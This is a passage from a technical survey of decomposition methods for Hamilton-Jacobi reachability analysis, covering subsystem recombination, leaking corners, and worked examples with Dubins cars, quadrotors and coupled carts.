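Back-projection puts no limit on z₂. If S₁ is a disc in a plane, its back-projection into three dimensions is an infinitely long cylinder.

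The failure set F must also split into F₁ for subsystem 1 and F₂ for subsystem 2. F can be the intersection of their back-projections, so that the system fails only when both subsystems are in their failure sets at the same moment. A square obstacle has this form, since a car is inside it only when its east-west and north-south positions are both within range. F can also be the union of the back-projections, so that failure in either subsystem is enough. The walls of a room have this form, since a drone crashes if it goes too far in any one direction. The failure function is l = max(l₁, l₂) for an intersection and l = min(l₁, l₂) for a union.

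A round pillar has neither form when p_x and p_y belong to different subsystems, because p_x² + p_y² ≤ r² couples them. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin note that one can always project the failure set onto each subsystem and use the intersection of the back-projections. For the pillar, this gives the enclosing square, which has 27 per cent more area, so the result is conservative. The restriction to boxes applies only to states that the subsystems don't share, and the failure set can have any shape in the shared states.

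### Exact recombination and the order of quantifiers

Let A(s) be the backward reachable set for failure exactly s seconds from now, and let A₁(s) and A₂(s) be the corresponding sets for the subsystems. Leave disturbances aside for the moment. The main safety theorem of Chen and colleagues covers failure sets that are intersections:

A(s) = proj₁⁻¹(A₁(s)) ∩ proj₂⁻¹(A₂(s))

This is exact even when the subsystems share both states and controls. The proof concerns the states outside A(s), which are those with an escape. A state z has an escape if

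there exists u such that (x₁ is outside F₁ or x₂ is outside F₂) after s seconds.

"There exists" distributes over "or", so this is equivalent to

(there exists u such that x₁ is outside F₁) or (there exists u such that x₂ is outside F₂).

A state is therefore safe at that moment exactly when at least one subsystem can escape. A car misses a square obstacle if it is clear of it in just one direction, so it never has to escape in both subsystems at once, and their shared steering causes no conflict.

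The same argument applies to the value functions and gives V = max(V₁, V₂), because the best achievable maximum of two numbers is the larger of their best achievable values. A controller can evaluate a state by looking up V₁ and V₂ in two small tables and taking the larger, so nobody has to build the full grid.

For a union, a state has an escape if

there exists u such that (x₁ is outside F₁ and x₂ is outside F₂) after s seconds.

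"There exists" does not distribute over "and". Each subsystem may have an escape of its own, but the two may require different values of a shared control, which produces the errors that He and colleagues study as leaking corners. If the controls are separate, each subsystem can use its own escape and the unsafe set is exactly the union:

A(s) = proj₁⁻¹(A₁(s)) ∪ proj₂⁻¹(A₂(s))

Union and intersection swap roles when the problem is to reach a goal. A vehicle that may choose between two goals needs only a control that reaches one of them, so the union is exact even when the subsystems share a control. The intersection is exact only when the subsystems have separate controls.

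Full decoupling also simplifies the partial differential equation. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) contains a short derivation for systems whose equations and input limits both separate into blocks. Their Hamiltonian is a sum with one term per subsystem:

H(z, ∇V) = H₁(x₁, ∇V₁-part) + H₂(x₂, ∇V₂-part) + …

where each part of the gradient holds the slopes in that subsystem's states. Suppose the failure set is a union, so that V = min(V₁, V₂). Wherever V₁ is the smaller, V does not change with the states of subsystem 2. Those slopes are zero, H reduces to H₁, and V obeys the same equation that V₁ already satisfies.

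The table summarises the results for avoiding a failure set. The last column assumes that the subsystems share no disturbance.

| Failure requires | Control | Set at one moment | Set at one moment, shared disturbance | Tube built from subsystem tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both subsystems (intersection) | Shared | Exact | Conservative | Conservative |
| Both subsystems (intersection) | Separate | Exact | Conservative | Conservative |
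| Either subsystem (union) | Shared | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Either subsystem (union) | Separate | Exact | At worst conservative | Exact |

Chen and colleagues mark the tube for an intersection as not recoverable because they look for exact or nearly exact reconstructions. Their definitions still imply that combining the subsystem tubes gives a conservative result, though sometimes a very conservative one.

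### The Dubins car

The Dubins car is small enough to solve on a full grid, so it provides a direct test. The obstacle is a square that extends 0.5 m from the origin in each direction, and the horizon is 0.5 s. To see how the two subsystems combine, suppose the car moves at 1 m/s, can turn at up to 1 rad/s, and is heading north from 0.8 m south of the obstacle's centre.

If the car is in line with the centre, the hardest turn moves it only 0.12 m sideways in half a second, so it remains 0.38 m inside the obstacle's east-west range and V₁ = −0.38. It also travels at least 0.48 m north, which leaves it 0.18 m or more inside the north-south range, so V₂ = −0.18. The larger value is −0.18, so the state is unsafe. If the car starts 0.47 m east of the centre line, a hard right turn takes it to 0.59 m, so V₁ is +0.09, while V₂ is still −0.18. The larger value is positive, so the car escapes past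 the corner even though it has no escape in the north-south subsystem.

Chen and colleagues computed the set directly and by decomposition, and the results were indistinguishable when overlaid. With 251 grid points per dimension, the direct computation took about 80 minutes on a desktop computer, and the decomposed computation took about 30 seconds. The full grid has 15.8 million points and the two smaller grids together have 126,000, a ratio of 125. The measured speedup of 160 is slightly larger because each point also takes less work in two dimensions than in three.

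The decomposed result may even be slightly more accurate. The numerical scheme adds more artificial smoothing as the number of dimensions increases, so two-dimensional grids blur the boundary less.

### A disturbance that acts on both subsystems

With disturbances, a state is safe at a given moment if, for every disturbance strategy, some control leaves x₁ outside F₁ or x₂ outside F₂. The escape may therefore depend on the disturbance. Under one gust, the car may be able to escape only to the side, and under another, only forward. The car is safe in both cases, but neither subsystem can escape under every gust, so recombination marks the state as unsafe.

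The error arises when the subsystems share a disturbance. The analysis uses the gust that is worst for sideways escapes in the east-west subsystem and the gust that is worst for forward escapes in the north-south subsystem, but a single disturbance cannot take both values at once. The reconstruction is exact again if each subsystem has a separate disturbance, because both gusts can then occur together.

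Chen and colleagues showed the effect on the Dubins car. They allowed disturbances of up to 1 in each position equation and up to 5 in the equation for the heading, which both subsystems share. The reconstructed tube was visibly larger than the true one in places. When they set the heading disturbance to zero and kept the position disturbances, the tubes matched.

### From sets to tubes

The results so far mostly concern a single moment, but verifying safety requires the tube. When failure requires both subsystems to be in their failure sets at the same time, intersecting their tubes loses information about timing. Suppose a vehicle starts 3 m west and 5 m south of the centre of a square obstacle 1 m across, and moves in a straight line at 1 m/s east and 1 m/s north. It is within the obstacle's east-west range from 2.5 to 3.5 s and within its north-south range from 4.5 to 5.5 s, so it misses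 the obstacle. Yet each subsystem enters its own failure set at some point, so the starting state is in the intersection of the two tubes.

The intersection contains every unsafe state, because a vehicle that cannot avoid failing in both subsystems at the same time cannot avoid failing in each of them. But over a long horizon it also contains almost any state from which the vehicle crosses the two ranges at different times. For a union with separate controls, the union of the tubes is exact, because entering either failure set at any time counts as failure.

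Chen and colleagues avoid the timing problem by computing A₁(s) and A₂(s) for each s up to the horizon, intersecting the two at that s, and then taking the union of the intersections over all s. This requires storing the subsystem value functions for every time step, which takes 2.5 GB for a hundred steps of a four-dimensional subsystem with 50 points per dimension.

The repair can miss unsafe states. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, restate a known result that the union of the sets is only guaranteed to be a subset of the tube. The reason is again the order of quantifiers. A state belongs to the union if every control puts the system in the failure set at the same moment, whereas it belongs to the tube if every control leads into the failure set at some moment, which can differ between controls.

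For example, suppose a vehicle that cannot stop drives along a track toward an obstacle 1 m long, at any speed between 1 and 2 m/s. If it starts 1.5 m away, it reaches the obstacle after 1.5 s at the lowest speed, but at the highest speed it has already passed through by 1.25 s. Every choice of speed leads to a collision, but there is no single moment when the vehicle would be inside the obstacle at every possible speed. The union therefore does not include this starting state, even though it is unsafe.

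Chen and colleagues prove that the union equals the tube if none of the sets A(s) within the horizon is empty. In the example, every set up to 1 s contains some starting positions, so the union is exact for horizons up to 1 s. Beyond 1 s the sets are empty, and for a 2-second horizon the union misses the positions between 1 and 2 m from the obstacle. Chen and colleagues note that the union may or may not equal the tube when some sets are empty, and they leave the general case open.

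However, the condition is not always sufficient. It fails, for example, if the track also has a ditch far down it that traps the vehicle permanently and counts as part of the failure set. A vehicle that starts in the ditch is in the failure set at every later moment under every control, so no A(s) is empty. But the ditch changes nothing near the obstacle, so the union still misses the same unsafe positions. The gap in the published proof is its assumption that a starting state belongs to the set for a given moment if one control puts the system in the failure set at that moment, when membership requires every control to do so.

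For the Dubins car over 0.5 s, no set was empty, and Chen and colleagues found that the reconstructed tube matched the direct one. When a direct computation is impossible, one can check the two approximations against each other. If the subsystems share no disturbance, the true tube lies between the union of sets, which may be too small, and the intersection of subsystem tubes, which may be too large, so the result is exact wherever the two agree. If the subsystems share a disturbance, each set may also be too large. The union can then be too small or too large, and only the intersection of tubes remains a safe bound.

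### A six-dimensional quadrotor as two four-dimensional problems

The acrobatic quadrotor is a model of a drone doing backflips in a vertical plane. Its states are horizontal position and velocity (p_x, v_x), vertical position and velocity (p_y, v_y), tilt φ and tilt rate ω. The controls T₁ and T₂ are the thrusts at its two ends:

ṗ_x = v_x

v̇_x = −(C_v/m) v_x − ((T₁ + T₂)/m) sin φ

ṗ_y = v_y

v̇_y = −g − (C_v/m) v_y + ((T₁ + T₂)/m) cos φ

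φ̇ = ω

ω̇ = −(C_φ/I) ω + (ℓ/I)(T₂ − T₁)

The constants are the mass m, moment of inertia I, distance ℓ from the centre to each end, gravity g, and the drag coefficients C_v and C_φ. Horizontal motion depends on the tilt but not on anything vertical, and vertical motion likewise depends on the tilt but not on anything horizontal. The model therefore splits into

x₁ = (p_x, v_x, φ, ω) and x₂ = (p_y, v_y, φ, ω)

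The subsystems share two states and both controls. With 50 points per dimension, they need 12.5 million grid points in total, compared with 15.6 billion for the full model. Earlier researchers studying the backflip replaced the full model with a chain of simpler ones because a six-dimensional grid was impractical.

The obstacle is a square that extends 1 m from the origin in each direction, at every speed and tilt. Because this is an intersection, the set at each moment can be reconstructed exactly despite the shared thrust. Chen and colleagues plotted three-dimensional slices of the six-dimensional sets and took the union of the sets over time as the tube. They had no direct solution for comparison, so confidence in the sets' accuracy depends on the theorem and the Dubins test. Confidence in the tube also depends on the weaker argument about unions over time. The calculation leaves out wind.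 A gust that rotated the drone would enter both subsystems through ω and make the sets conservative.

The split depends on the obstacle's square shape as much as on the equations. If the drone instead had to stay inside a square room, the failure set would be a union, and the two subsystems could require different thrusts. Two separate obstacles cause a similar problem because the drone must avoid both with the same pair of thrusts.

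### The ten-dimensional quadcopter

The ten-dimensional near-hover quadcopter is the main test case for high-dimensional reachability in this literature. It comes from experiments at Berkeley on learning-based model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. Its horizontal motion follows two identical sets of equations, one for each axis. For the x axis they are

ṗ_x = v_x + d_x

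v̇_x = g tan θ_x

θ̇_x = −d₁ θ_x + ω_x

ω̇_x = −d₀ θ_x + n₀ S_x

and the equations for y replace each subscript x with y. Vertical motion follows

ṗ_z = v_z + d_z

v̇_z = k_T T_z − g

The angles θ_x and θ_y are pitch and roll, and ω_x and ω_y are their rates. The controls are the desired pitch S_x, the desired roll S_y and the vertical thrust T_z. Wind enters as d_x, d_y and d_z. The symbols d₀ and d₁ are constants, not wind terms. Chen and colleagues used d₀ = 10, d₁ = 8, n₀ = 10 and k_T = 0.91.

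Starting from p_x, the search for a self-contained group adds v_x, then θ_x, then ω_x, whose equation contains nothing new. The whole system splits into three groups with no overlap:

x₁ = (p_x, v_x, θ_x, ω_x), x₂ = (p_y, v_y, θ_y, ω_y), x₃ = (p_z, v_z)

Each group has its own control and wind, so the subsystems are fully decoupled if the wind along each axis has a separate limit. A limit on total wind speed would link them, but replacing it with separate limits that allow all the same winds is conservative. With 50 points per dimension, the three grids hold about 12.5 million points and take 50 MB, compared with about 390 petabytes for the full grid.

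When the subsystems are fully decoupled, every row of the table for separate controls can be used. If the quadcopter must stay inside a rectangular room, the failure set is a union, the tubes recombine exactly, and V* is the smallest of the three subsystem values. If it must avoid a rectangular block in open space, the failure set is an intersection, and the earlier difficulties with tubes apply again. A diagonal wall couples p_x and p_y, so it fits neither form, although an engineer can enclose it in boxes.

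Chen and colleagues used the model to compute the states from which the quadcopter could reach a target box within 1 s. The box extended 1 m from the origin along each horizontal axis and 2.5 m vertically. The result showed that decomposition makes a ten-dimensional calculation feasible, but they did not compute a safe set, because the problem was to reach a goal rather than avoid a hazard.

The system splits cleanly partly because of the near-hover approximation. A real quadcopter accelerates sideways by tilting its thrust, so more thrust should produce more sideways acceleration, as it does in the six-dimensional model. The near-hover model sets sideways acceleration to g tan θ, which is correct when the vertical part of the thrust balances the weight. At a tilt of 10 degrees, it predicts 1.7 m/s² whatever the thrust, but a drone climbing at twice its hover thrust would accelerate sideways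 about twice as fast. The wind terms do not cover this error because they add to velocity, not acceleration. The reconstructed safe set can therefore be exact for the model but wrong for a drone that climbs at high thrust while tilted.

### Splitting the task instead of the states

A different kind of decomposition breaks up what the machine has to do. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, consider tasks such as reaching one goal, then another, while avoiding obstacles. Positive values mean success. Their method works backward through the task:

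1. Compute the value function V₀ for everything that remains after the first goal.
2. Replace the first goal's function r with min(r, V₀), which is positive only where the machine is at the first goal and can still complete the rest.
3. Solve an ordinary problem of reaching this new goal while avoiding the obstacles.

The result is exact when there is no disturbance. Hirsch and colleagues prove that it is also exact with a disturbance if waiting longer before starting the second part never makes the task easier. This condition holds if the second part is to reach more goals before a deadline under the same constraints, since waiting only uses up time. It can fail if the constraints become stricter after the first goal.

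Their counterexample is an uncontrolled point that starts at 0 and drifts along a line at up to 1 unit per second in either direction. The first goal is to be below 1.5 at some time between 1 and 2 s, or below 2.75 at some time between 3 and 4 s. After the visit that counts as reaching this goal, the point must stay above 1.5 between 2 and 3 s. The second goal is then met between 4 and 5 s, wherever the point is.

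The task succeeds whatever the drift. The point is always below 1.5 shortly after 1 s. If it has reached 2.75 or more by 3 s, it must have been above 1.5 throughout the previous second, so the early visit counts. If it is below 2.75 at 3 s, the later visit counts. But nobody can tell at the early visit which case will occur. The three-step method gives the task a negative value because it requires the rest of the task to be guaranteed at the moment of the visit.

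This method makes complicated tasks manageable but doesn't reduce the dimension, because each step still uses the full state space. A sequence of N goals requires N computations. If the goals can be reached in any order, the method needs a value function for every non-empty subset of them, which means 7 for three goals and 1,023 for ten.

Jiang, Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024) split tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "reach A, then B, and never enter C". Intersecting the reachable sets of the parts can give a wrong answer here too, so they check whether each set in the resulting tree is too large or too small before relying on the controller it produces.

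### Removing dimensions by symmetry

Splitting a system by states can fall short even when its equations decouple completely. Suppose two cars must stay more than half a metre apart. Each car moves independently of the other, but the failure set depends on both cars' positions, so no combination of a failure set for one car and a failure set for the other expresses it exactly.

Symmetry reduction suits this problem. Moving both cars 10 m east, or rotating the whole scene, changes nothing about whether they will collide. Maidens and Arcak (2018), in *Exploiting symmetry for discrete-time reachability computations*, use such transformations to reduce two Dubins vehicles from six dimensions to three. If the vehicles have positions (z, y) and (z̃, ỹ) and headings θ and θ̃, the remaining coordinates are

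(z̃ − z) cos θ + (ỹ − y) sin θ

−(z̃ − z) sin θ + (ỹ − y) cos θ

θ̃ − θ

These coordinates give the second vehicle's position and heading as seen from the first. Mitchell and colleagues derived a similar reduction by hand for two aircraft in their 2005 paper. Maidens and Arcak obtain the coordinates from the symmetries alone, using a general technique called the moving frame, so an engineer does not have to rewrite the equations of motion. At each step, the algorithm places the first vehicle at the origin, moves both vehicles forward with the original equations, and converts the result back to relative coordinates.

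In their example, the first vehicle tries to get the second into the view of its camera, which has a range of 0.5 units and covers 15 degrees to either side, and the second tries to stay out of view. With five grid points per dimension, one time step took 0.87 s in the reduced three-dimensional version and 176 s in the six-dimensional one. With 11 points, the three-dimensional version took 10.2 s, and the six-dimensional one did not finish within two hours. The code was unoptimised Python, so the ratios are more informative than the times.

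The reduction is exact, but it requires both the motion and the failure set to have the symmetry. A single fixed wall breaks the symmetry because the vehicles' absolute positions then matter. Maidens and Arcak work in discrete time, with a fixed step between decisions, and leave the extension to the continuous-time Hamilton-Jacobi equation for future work.

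## Subsystems that share a control or lack a state

Many machines do not meet the conditions for exact recombination. The drone in a square room from the previous section has subsystems that share both thrusts, and it fails if either subsystem fails, so the recombination formula can declare unsafe states safe. In a realistic car model, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate affect one another, so the states do not separate into self-contained groups. The solver can still use small grids if it treats the states missing from each grid as disturbances, but the resulting unsafe set can be much too large.

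### Two carts with one control

Suppose two carts run on the same track, at positions x and y. One control u, between −1 and 1, drives both, and a drift pushes them apart:

ẋ = u − 0.5

ẏ = u + 0.5

The system fails if x ≤ 0 or y ≥ 1. Each cart is a self-contained subsystem, with failure functions l₁ = x and l₂ = 1 − y. Both carts start at 0.5.

On its own, the first cart can stay safe forever, because u = 1 moves it away from 0 at half a unit per second. The second cart can also stay safe forever, with u = −1. Their infinite-horizon values are therefore V₁ = x and V₂ = 1 − y. Taking the smaller value, as one does for a union, gives 0.5 at the start, so the recombined function marks the state as safe.

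In fact the state is unsafe. Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that y − x grows by 1 per second whatever u is. After one second the carts are 1 unit apart and cannot both be strictly between 0 and 1, so the system has failed by then. A similar argument applies to every starting state, so the true safe set is empty, while the recombined one contains every state with x > 0 and y < 1.

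A safety filter built on the recombined function does not prevent the failure. If the learned controller holds u at 1, the second cart reaches 1 after a third of a second, when the first is at 0.67. The filter then has to hold the second cart in place, which takes u = −0.5 on average. That moves the first cart toward 0 at 1 unit per second, so it reaches 0 one second after the start.

### Leaking corners

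In their 2025 paper on the threshold strategy, He and colleagues compare the true value function V with the recombined one, V̂, and define the leaking corners as the states where the two differ:

L(t) = { z : V(z, t) ≠ V̂(z, t) }

They use the value function for a set at one moment, but the definition works equally well for tubes. For the carts and a tube with a horizon of T seconds, the true value is

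V = min { x, 1 − y, (x + 1 − y − T)/2 }

The third term arises because the sum of the two margins, x and 1 − y, shrinks by 1 per second, and the smaller margin cannot exceed half of their remaining sum. The recombined function V̂ lacks this term, so at the start it is 0.5 for every horizon T, while V is 0.5 − T/2.

The start is therefore a leaking corner for any positive horizon. With a horizon of 0.5 s, V is 0.25 and V̂ is 0.5. Both functions correctly classify the state as safe, but it is still a leaking corner because their values differ. The misclassification appears once the horizon reaches 1 s.

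The errors spread beyond the corner that gives the problem its name. At this corner, x = 0 and y = 1, the two failure boundaries meet. Keeping x from falling there requires u ≥ 0.5, and keeping y from rising requires u ≤ −0.5. The first errors appear along the line through this point where the two margins are equal. They then spread to every state whose margins differ by less than T, and eventually to the whole plane.

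The recombined value is too high because the calculation lets each cart have its own control. Extra freedom for the control can only raise the value, so V̂ is never below V and the errors make unsafe states look safe. He and colleagues, working from the theorems of Chen and colleagues, identify one other case with this kind of error, the intersection of two goals, where the formula can mark a state as able to meet both when no single control does so. When subsystems share a disturbance, the calculation gives each its own, which can only lower the value and so makes the result conservative.

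The problem also occurs without decomposition, as He and colleagues point out, when both "subsystems" are the full system. For example, an engineer might compute V separately for two obstacles on a full grid and keep the smaller value at each state. The result can classify a state between the obstacles as safe even though avoiding one means hitting the other.

### Looking for a common control

Lee, Chen and Tomlin (2019), in *Removing Leaking Corners to Reduce Dimensionality in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proposed an early repair. A later one, by He, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Admissible-Control-Reconstruction*, keeps track of controls as well as values:

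1. Solve each subsystem and compute its admissible control set, which describes the controls available to it at each state.
2. Combine these sets into one for the full system.
3. Compare the subsystems' sets to find the states where their controls conflict, and correct the result there.

In the carts example, the range that protects the first cart, from 0.5 to 1, does not overlap the range that protects the second, from −1 to −0.5.

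The 2023 method gives exact reachable sets and a matching control policy when the failure or goal set splits exactly. Otherwise it gives a conservative approximation, which a local update in the full state space can make exact. The published code compares the method with a direct solution for the three-dimensional Dubins car, and the researchers also demonstrated it on a six-dimensional system. According to the 2025 paper, the method works only with self-contained subsystems and a single scalar control.

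### Comparing values instead of controls

The threshold strategy needs only the subsystem values and also handles several controls at once, including separate controls with a joint limit, like the two motors on one battery in the previous section. The theory assumes that the controls enter the equations of motion linearly, and it does not account for disturbances.

Consider a state where V₁ is smaller than V₂. Take the control that is best for subsystem 1 and see what it does to subsystem 2. It gives subsystem 2 some value Ṽ₂, which is at most V₂. If Ṽ₂ is at least V₁, the same control achieves V₁ for the whole system and the recombined value is correct. If Ṽ₂ is below V₁, the recombined value is too high. With Δ = V₂ − Ṽ₂, the state is a leaking corner when

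|V₁ − V₂| < Δ

The project page by He and colleagues describes this as a necessary condition, meaning that leaks occur only where the subsystem values are close. The condition is also sufficient if subsystem 1 has only one best control. If it has several, the test may flag some correct states, which wastes time but does no harm.

The cart example agrees with the formula. At a single moment s seconds ahead, the second cart's margin is 1 − y − 1.5s under u = 1, the best control for the first cart. Under the second cart's own best control, it would be 1 − y + 0.5s, so Δ = 2s. A direct calculation gives the same width, because u can change the difference between the two carts' margins by at most 2 units per second.

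The correction works backward in time:

1. Solve the subsystems on their small grids and recombine them to get V̂ at every time step.
2. At the current step, flag the points of the full grid where |V₁ − V₂| < Δ.
3. At each flagged point, compute a new value with one ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi update in the full state space. Copy V̂ everywhere else.
4. Wherever the new value differs from V̂, add the neighbouring points to a list and update them too.
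5. Continue outward until the updates stop changing anything, then move to the next time step.

Because of the spreading in steps 4 and 5, the test needs to find only one leaking corner in each connected patch, and He and colleagues assume that every patch contains a state where V₁ = V₂. If a patch had no such state, the method could miss the patch and leave its values too high.

### Tests in two and six dimensions

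The smaller test used a point moving in a plane at up to 1 m/s, with a square goal extending 1 m from the origin in each direction. Each one-dimensional subsystem could use the full 1 m/s along its own axis. Moving that fast along both axes at once would require a speed of 1.41 m/s, so the subsystems conflicted on the diagonals, where the point is equally far from the goal along both axes.

On a grid of 101 by 101 points, 200 points were wrong after one step of 0.02 s. The test flagged 201, the number of grid points on the two diagonals. After ten steps, 1,344 points were wrong but the test flagged only 1,001, so it missed at least 343 errors. In theory it should miss none. The grid's artificial smoothing may have spread the errors to neighbouring points. The outward updates still corrected all the errors, and the largest remaining difference from the direct solution was about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

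The larger test used the planar quadrotor, split into the same two four-dimensional subsystems as before. The quadrotor failed if x ≤ 0 or y ≤ 0, as if there were a wall on one side and a floor below. The grid had 21 points per dimension, or 85.8 million in total.

| Test | Backward time | Solving the subsystems | Local correction | Direct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a plane | 0.02 s | 0.7 ms | 1.3 ms | 33 ms |
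| Point in a plane | 0.2 s | 4.7 ms | 161 ms | 336 ms |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.02 s | 2.4 s | 47.1 s | No time given |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.06 s | 6.8 s | 157.4 s | No time given |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.1 s | 11.8 s | 250.8 s | No time given |

In two dimensions, the speedup fell from about 16 times after one step to 2 times after ten, as the share of grid points that were wrong rose from 2 to 13 per cent. A longer horizon could remove the advantage. But the correction ran in ordinary Python without parallel processing, while the direct solver was heavily parallelised, so a better implementation would help.

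For the quadrotor, each step took about 50 s to compute. At that rate, computing a one-second horizon would take about 44 minutes. The speedup in six dimensions is unmeasured because there is no computation time for the direct solution to compare against.

The accuracy check for the quadrotor is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only the first time step of 0.02 s. Before correction, 3.89 million points differed from the full-grid solution, by as much as 0.04, and afterwards none did. But thrust in this model accelerates the drone by at most 1 m/s², which moves it no more than 0.0002 m in 0.02 s. A conflict over thrust could therefore change the value by at most 0.0004, which is too small for the check to detect because He and colleagues use 0.001 as the threshold for a difference.

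Most of the reported discrepancy therefore seems to come from how the grid estimates slopes along the crease where x = y. The number of wrong points supports this explanation, because exactly 3,889,620 grid points have x = y and different horizontal and vertical velocities. The test shows that local updates can reproduce a full-grid solution in six dimensions, but it is not good evidence that they repair errors caused by a shared control.

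The published algorithm also goes through every point of the full grid at every time step, so it saves computation but not memory. In ten dimensions, one copy of the value function would take about 67 TB even with only 21 grid points per dimension. A version that stored only the corrected points might avoid this memory use as long as there were few of them.

### Treating a missing state as a disturbance

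When a system has no self-contained subsystems, any small group of states depends on states outside the group. Mitchell and Tomlin proposed a general solution in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections* (2003). They solve the problem for a few of the states and treat the rest as disturbances, which take the worst possible values at each instant.

The failure set needs a projection as well. If x₁ contains the states on the small grid, the solver starts from

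l₁(x₁) = min over the missing states of l(x₁, missing states)

A point on the small grid therefore counts as a failure if any values of the missing states would make it one.

The result is conservative because the real values of the missing states are always among those the disturbance can take. The back-projection of the computed unsafe set therefore contains the true unsafe set. If the system is projected onto several groups of states, the intersection of the resulting back-projections also contains the true unsafe set. Mitchell and Tomlin demonstrated the method on two three-dimensional examples with two-dimensional projections, and discussed how to choose the projections.

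A poor choice of which states to keep can make the projection useless. Suppose we keep only the position of the braking car from the first section and treat its velocity as a disturbance between −4 and 4 m/s. The brakes now have no effect, because they act only on the velocity. In the worst case the car approaches the wall at 4 m/s forever, so every position is unsafe over an infinite horizon. The full model, with a = 1 m/s², requires a margin of only 8 m at that speed. The projection is more conservative because it lets the velocity jump to any value in that range at any moment.

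### Letting subsystems limit one another

In *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition*, Li and Chen (2019) use the tube computed for one subsystem to limit the values of another subsystem's missing states, instead of letting those states range over all their values.

They first draw a graph with one node for each state and an arrow from each state to every other state in its equation of motion. They then choose overlapping groups of connected states that are small enough to fit on a grid. Their main example is a chain of four states:

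ż₁ = z₂ + d, ż₂ = z₃, ż₃ = z₄, ż₄ = u

If z₁ is a position, then z₂, z₃ and z₄ are roughly velocity, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration. The only self-contained group that includes z₁ is the whole system. Li and Chen split the chain into (z₁, z₂), (z₂, z₃) and (z₃, z₄).

The first group lacks z₃, which appears in the equation for z₂. For each value of z₂, the solver uses the second group's current tube to find the values of z₃ that are unsafe together with that z₂, and the disturbance can take only those values. The second group gets its limits on z₄ from the third in the same way. All three tubes grow backward in time together, and the recombined value is the largest of the three groups' values.

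The restriction is justified because a state that will fail under the worst disturbance stays inside the full tube until it fails, so its projection onto each subsystem must lie inside that subsystem's tube. If z₂ and z₃ are outside the second group's tube, the full state is safe and the first group's computation can exclude it.

Li and Chen state that the computed value never exceeds the true one at any state, but the published proof has a gap. It takes the worst case over all values of the missing states, while the algorithm uses only the restricted range. The argument in the previous paragraph supports the claim for unsafe states, so the tube is still conservative apart from numerical error. At a safe state, however, the computed value can be higher than the true one, so an engineer should not read it as a guaranteed clearance.

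With a one-second horizon, the four-state chain took 2.5 s, compared with 420 s for the full grid, a 168-fold speedup. In three plotted slices, the computed tube was similar in shape to the true one but slightly larger. Li and Chen do not report the extra volume or distance, so the amount of conservatism can only be judged from the plots.

The method was also applied to a six-state model of a car, with two position coordinates, heading, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The computation used six overlapping groups of two or three states and took 17 minutes for a horizon of two seconds. There was no six-dimensional solution for comparison, so this run does not measure conservatism. In two simulated drives, a car that started outside the tube stayed safe and one that started inside it failed.

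Larger groups reduce the conservatism but require more computation. For a planar quadrotor, Li and Chen suggest groups of at most three states. With 50 points per dimension, the largest grid would have 125,000 points, compared with 6.25 million for each subsystem in the exact split, but the result would no longer be exact.

### Failure sets that do not project well

Li and Chen require the failure set to be an intersection of conditions on the subsystems. The two carts show the problem with a union. Every position x has some y that counts as a failure, so projecting onto x marks every position as unsafe, even over a horizon of zero seconds. Using each cart's own failure condition instead would bring back the leaking corners. Li and Chen mention the method of Lee and colleagues as a possible way to relax the requirement.

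Their car example shows how the restriction can affect what an engineer verifies. On a one-way road through a parking lot, a car must face roughly forward and have a positive forward speed. Breaking either rule should count as a failure, so the failure set should be a union. The computation instead uses the set of states where the car is on the road, faces the wrong way and has a negative forward speed. A car that drives forward in the wrong direction breaks a rule but is outside this set. The tube may be conservative for this set, but it does not verify the road's rules.

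### Positions that nothing else depends on

A solver can remove some states from the grid without treating them as disturbances. One such state is a terminal integrator, which accumulates the effect of the other states without influencing them. Position is often a terminal integrator, since a car's brakes work the same way wherever the car is on the road. Li and Chen credit Mitchell's 2011 work on terminal integrators with reducing the dimension by one.

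For the braking car, the boundary of the safe set is a single braking distance for each speed, so a table of 50 distances can replace the two-dimensional grid without adding conservatism.

This works because moving the car and the wall together does not change the braking distance. It would fail if the road were icy in some places, because the braking distance would then depend on position. A failure set with several boundaries in the same position variable can also need several tables. If a solver computes these tables separately and the system has only one control, recombining them can produce leaking corners. He and colleagues include this kind of computation in their general theory, but they tested their correction only on self-contained subsystems.

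### Fast states that settle

A state can also come off the grid if it settles much faster than the rest of the system changes. Hirsch and Herbert (2025), in *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems*, study systems with slow states z and fast states y:

ż = f(z, u, d) + M(z) A(z, u, d) y

ε ẏ = g(z, u, d) + A(z, u, d) y

The small number ε is the ratio of the two timescales. The matrix A describes how the fast states affect one another, and M describes how they affect the slow states.

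In ordinary control problems, engineers often set ε to zero and solve for y. This can give the wrong answer in a game against a disturbance, because both players can change their inputs as fast as y responds. Hirsch and Herbert cite work from the late 1970s that found this problem even in games with linear dynamics and a quadratic payoff.

Their class of systems avoids it because A appears in both equations. The second equation gives Ay = εẏ − g, and putting this into the first gives

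ż = f − Mg + εMẏ

Over time, the last term adds up to roughly εM times the total change in y. If y stays bounded, this sum vanishes as ε goes to zero, however quickly the inputs switch. The remaining system, ż = f − Mg, is smaller because it no longer contains the fast states.

The method also requires the fast states to be uniformly stable, with one energy-like function that decreases for every z, u and d when g is left out. In the smaller system, it must not matter whether the control or the disturbance moves first. The goal or failure set can depend only on the slow states.

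Hirsch and Herbert prove that the value function of the full system converges to that of the smaller one as ε goes to zero. Over any bounded region and time interval, the two differ by less than any chosen margin η > 0 once ε is small enough. The level sets of the smaller value function at −η and +η then give inner and outer bounds on the set of states from which the full system can reach a goal at a given time.

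The theorem does not give a value for ε₀, so an engineer who knows ε for a real machine still cannot get a valid margin from it. The result therefore supports the approximation without certifying a particular safe set. The result for tubes is even weaker for safety. Hirsch and Herbert give only an outer bound on the states from which the system can stay inside an acceptable set. This bound can prove that a state is unsafe, but not that a state is safe.

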